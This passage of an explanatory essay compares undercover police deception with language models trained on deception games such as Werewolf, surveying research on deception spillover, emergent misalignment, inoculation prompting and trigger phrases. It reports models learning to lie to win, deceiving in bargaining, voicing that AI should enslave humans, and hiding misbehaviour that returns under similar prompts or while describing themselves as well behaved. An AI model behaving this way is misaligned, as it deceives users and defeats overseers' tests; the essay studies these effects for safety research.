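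Tacit approval also makes the relationships weaker evidence about character. Rayner may have thought his licence covered such relationships. A man who knowingly breaks a rule shows more willingness to do wrong than one who follows the rules as his colleagues understand them. Even so, following them did not make it right to deceive a woman who trusted him. HN21 and HN302 kept their relationships secret from their managers, so they can't claim to have relied on their managers' approval.

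Institutions can also give false accounts without employing habitual liars. In 1978 the squad's officer HN13 stood trial in his cover name after a clash at a by-election, and a senior policeman told a court official that HN13 was an informant. Police management thus misled the court. ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026) reports a modern parallel. In July 2026 a tribunal found that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had given three courts a false account of its dealings with a journalist. MI5 maintained that it had neither confirmed nor denied that a violent neo-Nazi was its informant, but one of its officers had told the journalist that he was. The tribunal criticised "systemic failures" that let the false account persist. Its finding is not evidence about whether practice at deceiving had changed any officer's character.

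### The inquiry's uncertain future

The inquiry finished its open hearings on the SDS in September 2026, and its final report is due in 2027. It has not yet examined the NPOIU. In July the Home Office began consulting on whether the next phase should go ahead. *Campaigners fear 'spy cops' inquiry may be shut down* (Foot, 2026) reports that the inquiry had by then cost about £140 million. *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance, 2026) describes how many of the people spied on boycotted the consultation's questionnaire, which they called rigged, and published their own report in November.

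In August 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service was examining police evidence about some of the same conduct, involving 12 former officers, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Spies Who Infiltrated Activist Groups Could Face Charges* (2026). The prospect of a trial gives those officers another reason to say as little as possible.

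## Language models trained to deceive in games

No police force would assign recruits at random to spend years undercover, but researchers can run a similar experiment on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can make identical copies of a model, train one on a game of deception and another on something else, and give both the same tests of honesty. Since the copies start out the same, selection can't explain any difference between them.

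### How a model learns to play Werewolf

Researchers often use the party game Werewolf. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-player version in which two players are secretly werewolves and know each other's role. The other five are villagers, including a seer, who can learn one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player each night. The werewolves choose someone to eliminate each night, and each day the survivors talk and then vote on whom to throw out. The werewolves have to keep the villagers from identifying them.

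A program gives the model the rules, its role and a record of the game so far as text, and the model writes a statement or names a player to vote for.

Researchers can test a model on a game of deception without changing the model. In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) had three models play 60 games that included a Jester, who wins only by getting voted out. In half of the games, the model playing the Jester could read notes about tactics from its earlier games. DeepSeek-V3.1 won three of its ten games as the Jester without notes and seven of ten with them. But its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, stayed the same. Deleting the notes would restore the original model, so an experiment like this can't be used to find out whether practice at deceiving changes a model.

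Training changes a model's weights, and it often begins with imitation. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 331 games of Werewolf from 17 experienced players, who wrote down the reasons for their moves. The researchers fine-tuned a model on these games and on players' advice, including tips on how a werewolf can pass as the seer.

The next stage is usually *reinforcement learning*, in which the model plays many games and training makes what it did in the winning ones more likely. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model play each deal of the roles eight times. Suppose it wins two of the eight games, scoring 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each win gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7,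 and each loss gets a weight of about −0.6. The update uses these weights to make everything the model wrote in the two winning games more likely and everything it wrote in the six losing games less likely. Training also penalises the model for drifting too far from where it started.

Rewarding a model only for winning can teach it to lie. If werewolves who claim to be the seer tend to win, the model will make that claim more often. Xu and colleagues saw this happen with a somewhat different training method. At first, their model sometimes admitted to being a werewolf. Later it stopped admitting this and began claiming to be the seer and reporting investigations it had never made.

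Rewarding a model for winning also reinforces statements that did not help it win. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* that rewarding only the final result did not reliably teach models to play well. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and then fell back to about 0.38. Ye and colleagues instead judged each move separately. For example, they treated a speech as probably bad if the other players then voted the speaker out. Their model won 12 of 20 games against experienced human players, including seven of the ten it played as the werewolves.

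Researchers testing for spillover therefore have to check that the model learned to deceive. If it didn't, its honesty elsewhere would not be evidence against spillover.

### Whether lies in a game are a different kind of lie

Ye and colleagues compare their model's lies to bluffing in poker. They call such bluffs "fundamentally different from real-world deception", because players accept deception as part of the game, but add that developers should keep these abilities confined to games. The two remarks are compatible, since a lie can be innocent in a game and still require a skill that is dangerous elsewhere. However, the difference they describe is moral, and their experiments measured only how the model played Werewolf, so they do not show whether a model trained to lie in games still treats real-world deception differently.

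Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, warn that programs built to win trust in hidden-role games use the same principles as disinformation campaigns, so people could easily adapt the techniques. They propose four risk levels for research on deception, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Extended deception among people who have consented would typically be at the second level, which requires restricted access to the code. From the third level up, anyone who built a deceptive system would also have to develop ways to detect it.

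Starace and colleagues mainly fear that somebody else will use the model's talent for deception. For example, a fraudster might use a model that plays Werewolf well to telephone pensioners. This could happen even if the model were no more willing to deceive than before. Rousseau feared instead that an actor would use his own talent to seduce somebody.

Some evidence suggests that lies in games and other lies have something in common inside a model. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes work in which researchers found a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with honesty and adjusted it. The model then scored higher on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to lie, and deceived less as an impostor in the game *Among Us*. If the two kinds of lie were wholly separate, adjusting the same pattern should not have affected both. But this doesn't show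 that practising one kind makes the other more common. A drug that made people's voices shake would interfere with both bluffing at poker and swindling customers, but that wouldn't show that playing poker leads people to swindle.

### Honesty outside the game

He and colleagues come closest to testing directly for spillover. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Werewolf and two other hidden-role games. Its win rate in these games against a larger model rose from 33% to 57% after imitation training, and to 81% after 180 updates of reinforcement learning.

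They then tested it with AI-LieDar, which is unrelated to these games. In 290 conversations, the model acted as an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product. Another model played the human and judged whether the assistant had told the truth, partially lied by concealing or equivocating, or said something outright false.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
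|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

During reinforcement learning, the model shifted from outright falsehoods, which fell by about 16 percentage points, to partial lies, which rose by about 18. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly.

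Its play changed similarly. In the hidden roles, it stated things it knew to be false less often (from 13% of speeches after imitation to 7% after 240 updates), but more often accused players it knew to be innocent (from 22% to 40%). Other players can check a false claim about a past vote, but not a vague suspicion. The model may therefore have carried over a way of deceiving from the game, rather than a greater willingness to deceive. That is only partly reassuring, because a customer may find an evasive answer harder to see through than a plain lie.

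The results count against the simplest version of the habituation argument, since the model was still more truthful after more than 50,000 hidden-role games than before any training. All of that improvement came from imitation, after which its answers were shorter and more often named the problem. Reinforcement learning neither added to the improvement nor significantly reduced it. The model had also practised honesty, because most players in these games are on the side that benefits from the truth. During reinforcement learning, its seers became more likely to announce what they had learned (from 35% of speeches to 63%). If a card player's honest dealings in life count towards his character, these announcements should count too.

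The model's skill at deceiving was also fairly narrow. Over 180 updates, its win rate in the hidden roles rose from 52% to 74% against the opponent it trained with, but stayed at 37.5% against an unfamiliar one.

But He and colleagues did not train a comparison copy of the model in only the honest roles, so we can't tell how much of the change came from playing deceptive roles. The model had also been dishonest in about 85% of the conversations before training, which left little room for it to get worse. With only 290 conversations, the test could easily have missed a fall of five percentage points in truthfulness.

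### Other narrow training that spreads

Bargaining is a harder case than Werewolf, because it is less clear what the other side has agreed to. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to haggle over everyday goods, with a reward equal to the share of the possible gain it captured. For example, if a seller would accept $1 for a bag of rice and the buyer would pay $2, a price of $1.80 gives the seller a reward of 0.8.

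Another model, which was given both sides' true limits, rated honesty on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being helpful even against one's own interest. Training as a buyer lowered the trained model's honesty rating by 0.35 points, and training as a seller lowered it by as much as 0.72. The trained buyers and sellers also got better prices. With one training method, the sellers pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the buyer, so the buyer lost money on average by agreeing.

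Rewarding profit was enough to teach the models to deceive, without any explicit reward for deception. But Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured honesty only during bargaining, much as the studies of three-year-olds measured deceit only within the hiding game.

Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, did test a model on tasks other than the one it was trained on. They trained it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate. Typically, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. They rewarded the model for its own points against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. Afterwards it was more selfish in the Dictator Game, where one player decides how to divide something with another who has no say.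 It also gave more selfish or individualistic answers on a measure of how people weigh their own interests against others', and on a questionnaire about narcissism.

This is spillover of selfishness rather than deceit, because a player can defect without misleading anyone. The Dictator Game also resembles the prisoner's dilemma, since in both a player decides how much to take at another's expense. May, who thought habits transfer only between situations with shared elements, would have expected that part of the result. The narcissism questionnaire is less like the training, but it measures self-description rather than selfish behaviour.

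Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, a surprising effect called *emergent misalignment*. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) credits the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4o then said that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), it gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, compared with none before the training.

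Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether training models on bad medical advice also makes them dishonest. They mixed the advice into ordinary training examples, then used part of the MASK benchmark to measure how often the models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. With about 100 bad answers to 10,000 ordinary examples, or 1%, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25% lower than the original model's and more than 30% lower than that of a copy trained on the ordinary examples alone.

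Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, was less sensitive, with the same 1% of bad advice lowering its honesty score by about 8%. On a second test, which compares a model's written reasoning with its final answer, it was deceptive in 25.7% of cases after ordinary training, 21.1% with 5% bad advice and 26.7% with 50%. The rate was lowest with 5% bad advice, which would not be expected if bad advice steadily eroded this model's honesty.

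Nobody had licensed this behaviour. Someone who asks for medical help or code has not agreed to a game in which they might get harmful advice or sabotaged code. The experiments show that practising one kind of wrongdoing can make a model dishonest elsewhere, which is some reason to worry about deception games too. But the behaviour the models were trained on is closer to an infiltrator's betrayal of a friend than to a bluff at cards.

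Emergent misalignment was also much weaker in smaller Qwen models than in GPT-4o, according to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. The Qwen3-4B model that He and colleagues trained on Werewolf is even smaller, so a larger model might react differently to the same games.

### False answers that did not spread

Training a model to give false answers does not always make it dishonest. In one experiment, researchers asked Qwen 2.5 32B to judge from 400 blog posts whether each writer was a man or a woman. It got 29% wrong, often with plausible reasoning. The researchers trained some copies of the model on its wrong answers and others on its right ones, then tested them on unrelated matters, such as whether they would repeat the Chinese government's account of events it censors. Both kinds of training changed the copies' behaviour by about the same amount.

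The researchers also looked for false answers that seemed to contradict what the model knew, since a mistake isn't a lie. They selected 34 persuasive wrong answers. A simple statistical test of the model's internal activity before it answered could identify the writer's true sex 74% of the time. Training on these answers made the model repeat official Chinese views somewhat more, but made no difference on the MASK test of lying under pressure.

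This counts against the idea that any practice at saying false things creates a general habit of deceit. It is weaker evidence about Werewolf, because the wrong answers didn't help the model win anything or require it to keep up a false story. Thirty-four examples may also have been too few. The researchers also tried telling the model to play a deceiver, but the results were inconsistent.

### Whether training changes a model's character

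One explanation for these mixed results is that the effects of fine-tuning spread when it changes a model's "character". A version of this idea, the *Persona Selection Model*, starts from the fact that a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of people from the text it reads. Later training makes it act mostly as one of them, a helpful assistant. Rewarding it for sabotaging code then strengthens whatever traits would make an assistant do that, including malice, which also appears in other conversations. A wrong guess about a blogger's sex doesn't suggest malice, so the effects of training on such guesses wouldn't be expected to spread.

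Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared training on malicious traits with training on incorrect advice. They generated answers in the style of an evil assistant to ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance. They fine-tuned copies of two models on these answers, and other copies on merely incorrect advice. A judge model then scored the copies' answers to a varied set of questions for misalignment, on a scale from 0 to 100. Only a clear intention to harm or control people, or encouragement of illegal or plainly unethical acts, counted as misalignment.

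The copies trained on evil answers scored much higher than those trained on incorrect advice, which scored close to zero. The copies trained on incorrect advice also did worse than the original models on a broad test of knowledge, but the evil copies did about as well, so a loss of knowledge does not explain their misalignment. Su and colleagues conclude that training on character causes stronger and broader misalignment than training on errors.

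The comparison is a little unfair, because one set of copies had practised malice and the test measured malice. It is less surprising for training on evil answers to produce evil answers than for training on insecure code to do so. The near-zero scores for incorrect advice also depend on the strict definition. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that a larger model trained on bad medical advice often gave harmful answers to questions on other subjects. Hu and colleagues found that training on such advice made models less honest.

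Weckauff and colleagues also found that a model can describe itself as well behaved and still give harmful answers. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material, then asked each version whether a description of a well-behaved AI or a badly behaved one fitted it better. The versions trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports chose the badly behaved AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice chose the well-behaved AI every time. Yet these three versions gave harmful answers to between 65% and 97% of the questions when the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each.

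A single malicious character would not easily produce both patterns. The finding also means researchers can't test a model's honesty just by asking the model about it, for much the same reason they can't rely on an undercover officer's description of himself.

Ye and colleagues claim that lies in games are different, and the character explanation supports this claim better than their own argument does. Someone who gives a patient harmful advice is probably careless or cruel, but someone who lies in the werewolf role in Werewolf is probably just playing the game. The texts a model learns from presumably include many honest people who enjoy such games. If training strengthens the traits that best explain an act, bluffing in a game should strengthen competitiveness or a liking for games more than dishonesty.

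That argument assumes the model connects the lies with the game. Su and colleagues showed that a model can learn to restrict a character to one context. They trained models on 500 malicious answers to questions that began with a trigger phrase, and 500 good answers to the same questions without it. The trained models showed the malicious traits strongly when the phrase was present and hardly at all otherwise. The 500 good answers had taught them this apparent separation of roles by showing where the boundary lay. Training on Werewolf alone gives a model no examples of how to behave outside the game. It is a separate question whether an instruction that permits the behaviour during training, as in inoculation prompting, could replace those examples.

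### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of deceptive roles in a game that licenses deception. Researchers could do this by training some copies of a model only as werewolves and others only as villagers, with the same number of updates. They would also need copies trained on a cooperative game with nothing to hide, because villagers practise suspecting people, which might itself change them. The original model should be honest most of the time, so that a decline in honesty could be detected, and large enough to be susceptible to emergent misalignment.

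Each group would need several copies, because differences in honesty between two single copies could arise by chance. He and colleagues trained ten models with the same method, and their final win rates in unfamiliar games still ranged from about 41% to 51%.

The tests should include situations that resemble the game, such as answering an accusation, and others that don't, such as telling a user that a task has failed. The researchers should also repeat the tests after further ordinary training to see whether any change lasts. If practice forms character, the werewolf copies should become less truthful than the villager copies, and the gap should grow with the number of games. If models can keep the game separate, the werewolf copies should win more games as werewolves but be no less truthful elsewhere.

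Aristotle's principle leaves open what makes two activities alike, and another group of copies could help answer that question. These copies would practise the same kinds of false claims and accusations as the werewolf copies, but to someone who had asked for honest advice. If they became dishonest elsewhere and the werewolf copies did not, the listener's agreement would matter more than the practice of saying false things.

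## Whether marking deception as permitted contains it in models

A model playing Werewolf reads the rules and its role before each move, so every lie it learns from follows text that permits it. A training technique called *inoculation prompting* relies on the same kind of permission. Researchers add an instruction to the training examples that requests or permits some bad behaviour, then leave the instruction out once people start using the model. If the behaviour then appears only with the instruction, permission could contain deception in a model, much as defenders of role separation think it does in a poker player.

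### How an instruction keeps a lesson from spreading

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate the technique with a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They had answers to arithmetic problems, all in capitalised Spanish, and wanted a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the result and then removed the instruction. When asked to be concise, the model answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, although the examples contained no English answers. Another copy, trained with an instruction to use capitals instead, answered in normally capitalised Spanish 96% of the time.

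Fine-tuning changes a model most when the model gave the training examples a low probability. If an instruction already makes Spanish answers likely, training on them does little to change what the model does by default. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this as explaining the behaviour away. People reason similarly when they see a man in a cape at a fancy-dress party and conclude nothing about how he usually dresses.

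Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper from the same month, put the idea into an equation. Applied to lying, it is:

change in ordinary lying = k × (lying that training rewards − lying that the instruction already produces)

Here k is the share of the change from training that carries over to conversations without the instruction. Suppose a model normally lies in 10% of its answers and training would raise this to 90%. If researchers add an instruction that makes the untrained model lie 80% of the time, training adds only 10 points. With k at 0.9, 9 of those points carry over, so the model ends up lying in 19% of ordinary answers instead of 90%. With a weaker instruction that made the untrained model lie 30% of the time, it would end up lying in 64% of ordinary answers. With an instruction that made it lie every time, the figure would fall to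 1%, because training would then reduce lying from 100% to 90%.

The equation makes the simplifying assumption that training always reaches the level it rewards. But when Wichers and colleagues measured k for eight traits, such as playfulness and scepticism, it was usually close to 1. They also found, as the equation predicts, that an instruction to be playful stopped a model from learning empathy they wanted it to learn, because playful answers tend to be empathetic as well.

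### What the first experiments found

Wichers and colleagues tried the technique on four kinds of bad behaviour. In one experiment, a model learned from programming answers that all cheated by returning the exact value a visible test checked for. When training included an instruction to write code that passed only that test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than a copy trained on the same answers without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model even solved more problems than it had before training.

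The other experiments tested the technique on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong sums and abusive replies in online arguments. It reduced the bad behaviour in each, but not with every wording. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's sum was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. Instructions to praise the user made the model praise people less, but it still agreed with their mistakes, so permission to flatter evidently did not extend to misleading them.

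Tan and colleagues used the technique against emergent misalignment. They trained models on insecure code, cheating at tasks and eccentric tastes in art, all of which can cause it. One instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", almost eliminated the broader misbehaviour in all three cases. The models kept the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Someone training a model on Werewolf would similarly want it to be able to bluff without becoming dishonest.

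In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong instruction cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3% in three models. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite a report that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in commercial training, where models had learned to cheat for reward. Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6.

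Honesty may be harder to protect than these results suggest, because a model can stop affirming a false claim without stating the truth. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested inoculation prompting with sums that users had got wrong, and found that it rarely led models to correct the mistake.

### Permission or provocation

In a discussion of the experiments under the post *Inoculation prompting*, one of the researchers says that these instructions work by provoking the model to behave worse than the examples do, so that training does not strengthen the bad behaviour. Some of the researchers, including this one, started with roughly the idea that the instructions work as a licence does, by telling the model that the behaviour is acceptable here and so implies nothing about what it should do elsewhere. The researcher explains in the same discussion having given up that idea.

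The evidence mostly supports the newer account. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues checked, instructions that provoked more bad behaviour before training tended to give more protection afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the instructions provoked no cheating because the model had not yet learned to follow instructions. They still gave some protection, so provocation can't be the whole explanation.

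A result from Tan and colleagues suggests that the meaning of an instruction added during training can matter very little. They told one copy of GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of random numbers. After training on those lists, another copy named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, compared with 10% before. Telling the second copy to love owls during its training prevented the increase. Telling it to hate owls also prevented the increase, but telling it to love birds did not.

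Riché and colleagues used no instructions. They trained a small set of extra weights to produce the bad behaviour, attached them to the model during the main training and then removed them. On average across nine experiments, this suppressed bad behaviour at least as well as an instruction did, although the margin is uncertain. The model doesn't need to be told that the behaviour is permitted for this method to keep it from spreading.

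The type of training may also matter. Mallen, who co-wrote the paper by Wichers and colleagues, points out that general instructions have worked well in reinforcement learning, whereas imitation training has needed instructions that describe the exact misbehaviour. This is mildly encouraging for games of deception, because models usually master them by reinforcement learning and the rules give only a general permission to mislead.

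### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Inoculated models often behave badly again when a prompt merely resembles the training instruction. Tan and colleagues found that "You are evil" easily brought back the misalignment in their model. "You write secure code" also partly brought it back, even though the model had learned to do the opposite.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied this more thoroughly, including with a training set of obvious lies. As with insecure code, inoculation stopped the model from misbehaving in ordinary conversations, but the training instruction brought the misbehaviour back. So did innocent instructions of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. These instructions triggered less misbehaviour when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning, but they still triggered some.

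Earlier researchers had trained a model on insecure code that users requested for teaching, a case close to a real licence, and the model had seemed to remain well behaved. When Dubiński and colleagues re-examined this case, they found that the model became misaligned if a prompt mentioned an educational purpose, so a legitimate reason for writing insecure code had become a trigger for much worse behaviour. Tan and colleagues had seen the same after telling such a model "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", which had no such effect on the original model.

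*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps to explain these leaks. It compared models' internal activity under different prompts. The closer this activity was to that produced by the training instruction, the more bad behaviour returned. This fits May's view that habits transfer between situations with shared elements, though for models the shared element can be sentence structure.

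Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven experimental set-ups and found that part of the apparent protection does not depend on what the instruction means. If every training example begins with the same arbitrary sentence, a model may show what it has learned only when it sees that sentence again. This can keep good behaviour as well as bad from appearing in ordinary conversations. Varying the wording helps more of the good behaviour appear there, but more of the bad appears too.

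Werewolf training would presumably have the same weakness. The rules should limit some of the lying to the game, which would fit the finding that a model trained on hidden-role games was no less truthful afterwards. But the lying might return in conversations that resemble the game, such as when a user accuses the model of something or asks it to keep a colleague's secret, or even after the words "this is not a game". No one seems to have tested this.

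### Marking the boundary with an invented word

One way to avoid accidental triggers is to mark the permission with a word that nobody uses. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new word to a model's vocabulary as the name of a "quarantine" mode. They first trained the model on many documents describing AI systems that behave badly in this mode, for the benefit of safety researchers, and well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned it to give dangerous advice about money, medicine and extreme sports while telling it that it was in the mode.

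Outside the mode, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not read the documents. Misbehaviour on other subjects fell from 41% to 17%. But the misbehaviour spread beyond the mode when O'Brien and colleagues told the model, in ordinary English, that it was in a similar mode.

| What the model was told | Dangerous advice | Misbehaviour on other subjects |
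|---|---|---|
| It is an AI assistant | 21% | 17% |
| It is in quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |
| It is in sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| It is in simulation mode | 43% | 33% |

Before the model learned to give dangerous advice, none of these phrases had increased its misbehaviour. The documents had explained at length why bad behaviour was acceptable in only one place, which is about as close as anyone has come to teaching a model the reason for a licence. The model still treated a simulation as similar enough to that place to count. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which uses no invented word, did at least as well overall.

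The model could also learn a boundary that nobody intended. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues rewarded it for giving dangerous advice while following formatting rules, such as avoiding exclamation marks. Afterwards, it gave more dangerous advice when a question came with formatting rules, even outside quarantine mode.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, had more success with a different kind of invented word. They trained the word to stand for the bad behaviour while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, used it alone as the instruction during fine-tuning, and deleted it before anyone could use the model. After ordinary inoculation against reckless sports advice, typing the English instruction made one model misaligned in 32% of its answers. After inoculation with the invented word, the figure was 0.1%. O'Brien and colleagues had explained their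 word in English and used it in English sentences, which may be why other English words could stand in for it.

This method hides the behaviour without removing it. In two of the three models, an automated search with access to the weights could find prompts that partly brought it back. The method also failed on the task closest to dishonesty, which tested whether a model would affirm users' wrong sums. One model did so 27% of the time after inoculation with the invented word, against 30% with no inoculation. An English instruction reduced this to 18%.

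### Whether a model in a role believes its lines

Diderot thought that part of a great actor stays detached from the role. Researchers can look for something similar in a model by checking whether it still distinguishes true statements from false ones internally while it plays a character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have believed some things now known to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether.

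They measured the models' internal view with a *truth probe*, a simple statistical test that learns to tell true statements from false ones by the activity they produce inside the model. Its scores were scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also had the model assert a false claim, then challenged the claim and recorded whether the model stood by it. They then checked whether the model relied on the claim when answering a related question. The table gives their results for a large model, Llama 3.3 70B.

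| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 examples of the character talking | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad advice causing emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After light training, the model answered fluently as Darwin, but what it represented as true hardly changed. It usually retracted its claims when challenged, often while staying in character. The deeper method trained the model to prefer answers that fitted a written account of the character's outlook, then trained it on its own descriptions of itself as that character. This changed what the model represented as true more than light training did, and made it much less likely to retract its claims when challenged.

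Emergent misalignment had the largest effect, although nobody had asked the misaligned model to play a character. The probe's scores for that model shifted most on false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities, a subject far from its training, and barely moved on neutral facts. The comparison is inexact because the misaligned model was tested on different false statements from the models playing historical figures. The probe may also respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds.

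This is some support for role separation in models, at least when the role is shallow. But a model can keep track of the truth and still be dishonest. Like the expert liar in Plato's dialogue, a model that plays a werewolf well has to remember the truth, in this case that it is a werewolf. If training on Werewolf made the model more willing to lie to users, a truth probe might not detect the change.

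Sturgeon and colleagues also left the instruction to play the character in place during the tests. Their results for historical figures are therefore comparable to scans of actors mid-performance, and do not show what the model would believe after the role ended.

### How far training in good character reaches

Developers could instead try to train a model to have a character good enough to withstand practice at deceiving. Experiments from 2026 suggest that such training improves behaviour in ordinary conversations more reliably than in unusual ones. Dubiński and colleagues first trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still gave misaligned answers when a prompt asked for the answer formatted as program code.

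Training a model to behave well before it sees bad examples may not be enough either. Two of the three models in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* had early training designed to make them better behaved. After narrow training on bad examples, they gave misaligned answers about as often as the third model, which lacked that early training. The added instruction protected all three equally well.

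Character training can nevertheless change much more than how a model speaks. In the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, models with the deeper training were 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern truths that their characters' contemporaries would have rejected. A similar method might make honesty equally pervasive, but this remains a guess because the researchers chose the characters for their outdated beliefs and not their virtues.

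A model's good character can even make it worse at playing villains. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to play fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and had another model score how faithful the portrayals were. The average score fell from 3.21 for heroes to 2.62 for villains. The models had particular trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, often making them crudely aggressive instead of cunning.

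Yi and colleagues attribute the models' poor portrayal of cunning villains to safety training. If they are right, these models resemble the children in Singapore who lied less after an adult told them that the rules allowed lying. But they compared finished models and did not test the same model before and after safety training, so cunning villains may just be harder to write. Developers might welcome a model that plays such villains poorly, whatever the cause.

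### Where people and models differ

A poker player can explain why bluffing is allowed at the table, and he can use that explanation to decide what to do in new cases, such as when an opponent is too drunk to consent. Telling him that he is not playing poker does not make him bluff. An inoculated model, however, may respond to the opposite of its instruction almost as it does to the instruction itself, which suggests that it has learned to react to a cue without learning why the deception is allowed. People respond to labels too, as the experiment with the Community Game and the Wall Street Game suggested, so the difference may be one of degree.

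A person in a deceptive role usually has a life outside it, and the habituation argument counts honest dealings there as practice in honesty. A model has the same weights in every role, and if developers train it only on Werewolf, it gets no practice in being honest with anyone outside the game. Developers can supply that practice by mixing in good examples, as Africa and Holmes did by making half of their training examples clean. But mixing does not guarantee that bad behaviour stays confined to the task it was trained on. When 90% of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversation, Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in normal use, and 25% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task.

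An officer who can't bear to deceive his targets can ask to come home, and the work then stops changing him. But a model that refuses to deceive even with permission may be changed more by the training than one that complies. Riché and colleagues found that models with safety training refused to produce hate speech even when the training instruction told them to. Because the instruction did not elicit hate speech, it gave no protection, and further training on hate speech taught the models to produce it in general.

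Some findings about people plausibly carry over to models. Clear boundaries matter for models as they do for poker players, but what counts as clear differs: for a model, a deleted word is a sharper boundary than a careful explanation. Immersion also seems to matter. Deeper character training changed more of what a model represented as true, and Wichers and colleagues saw early signs that inoculation protects less well as training continues. This is a reason to be more careful with a model that plays 50,000 games than with one that plays 500.

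Supervision probably matters even more for models, because they learn directly from whatever earns a reward. Riché and colleagues note that an inoculating instruction used during reinforcement learning can, by giving permission, lead a model to try more of the otherwise forbidden strategies. Tacit approval from managers seems to have similarly encouraged undercover officers to have sexual relationships with activists. Developers who use inoculating instructions may contain the spillover but see more misconduct within the role.

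Other findings about undercover officers have no obvious counterpart in models. A model training on Werewolf doesn't miss its family, fear a beating if it is discovered, or drink with drug dealers. Much of the harm that Farkas, Girodo and Macleod recorded could have come from pressures like these, so their figures are no guide to how often a model would go wrong.

Researchers also have far more control over a model than any police force has over an officer. They can keep a copy from before the training, question both copies in thousands of ways and discard the trained one if it has got worse. Retraining is less dependable, since 10,000 good conversations left some of the bad behaviour in place. Testing helps only if the questions include situations that resemble the role, such as accusations, secrets and other games, as well as statements that no game is going on. The models that Dubiński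 and colleagues studied would have passed tests without such questions.
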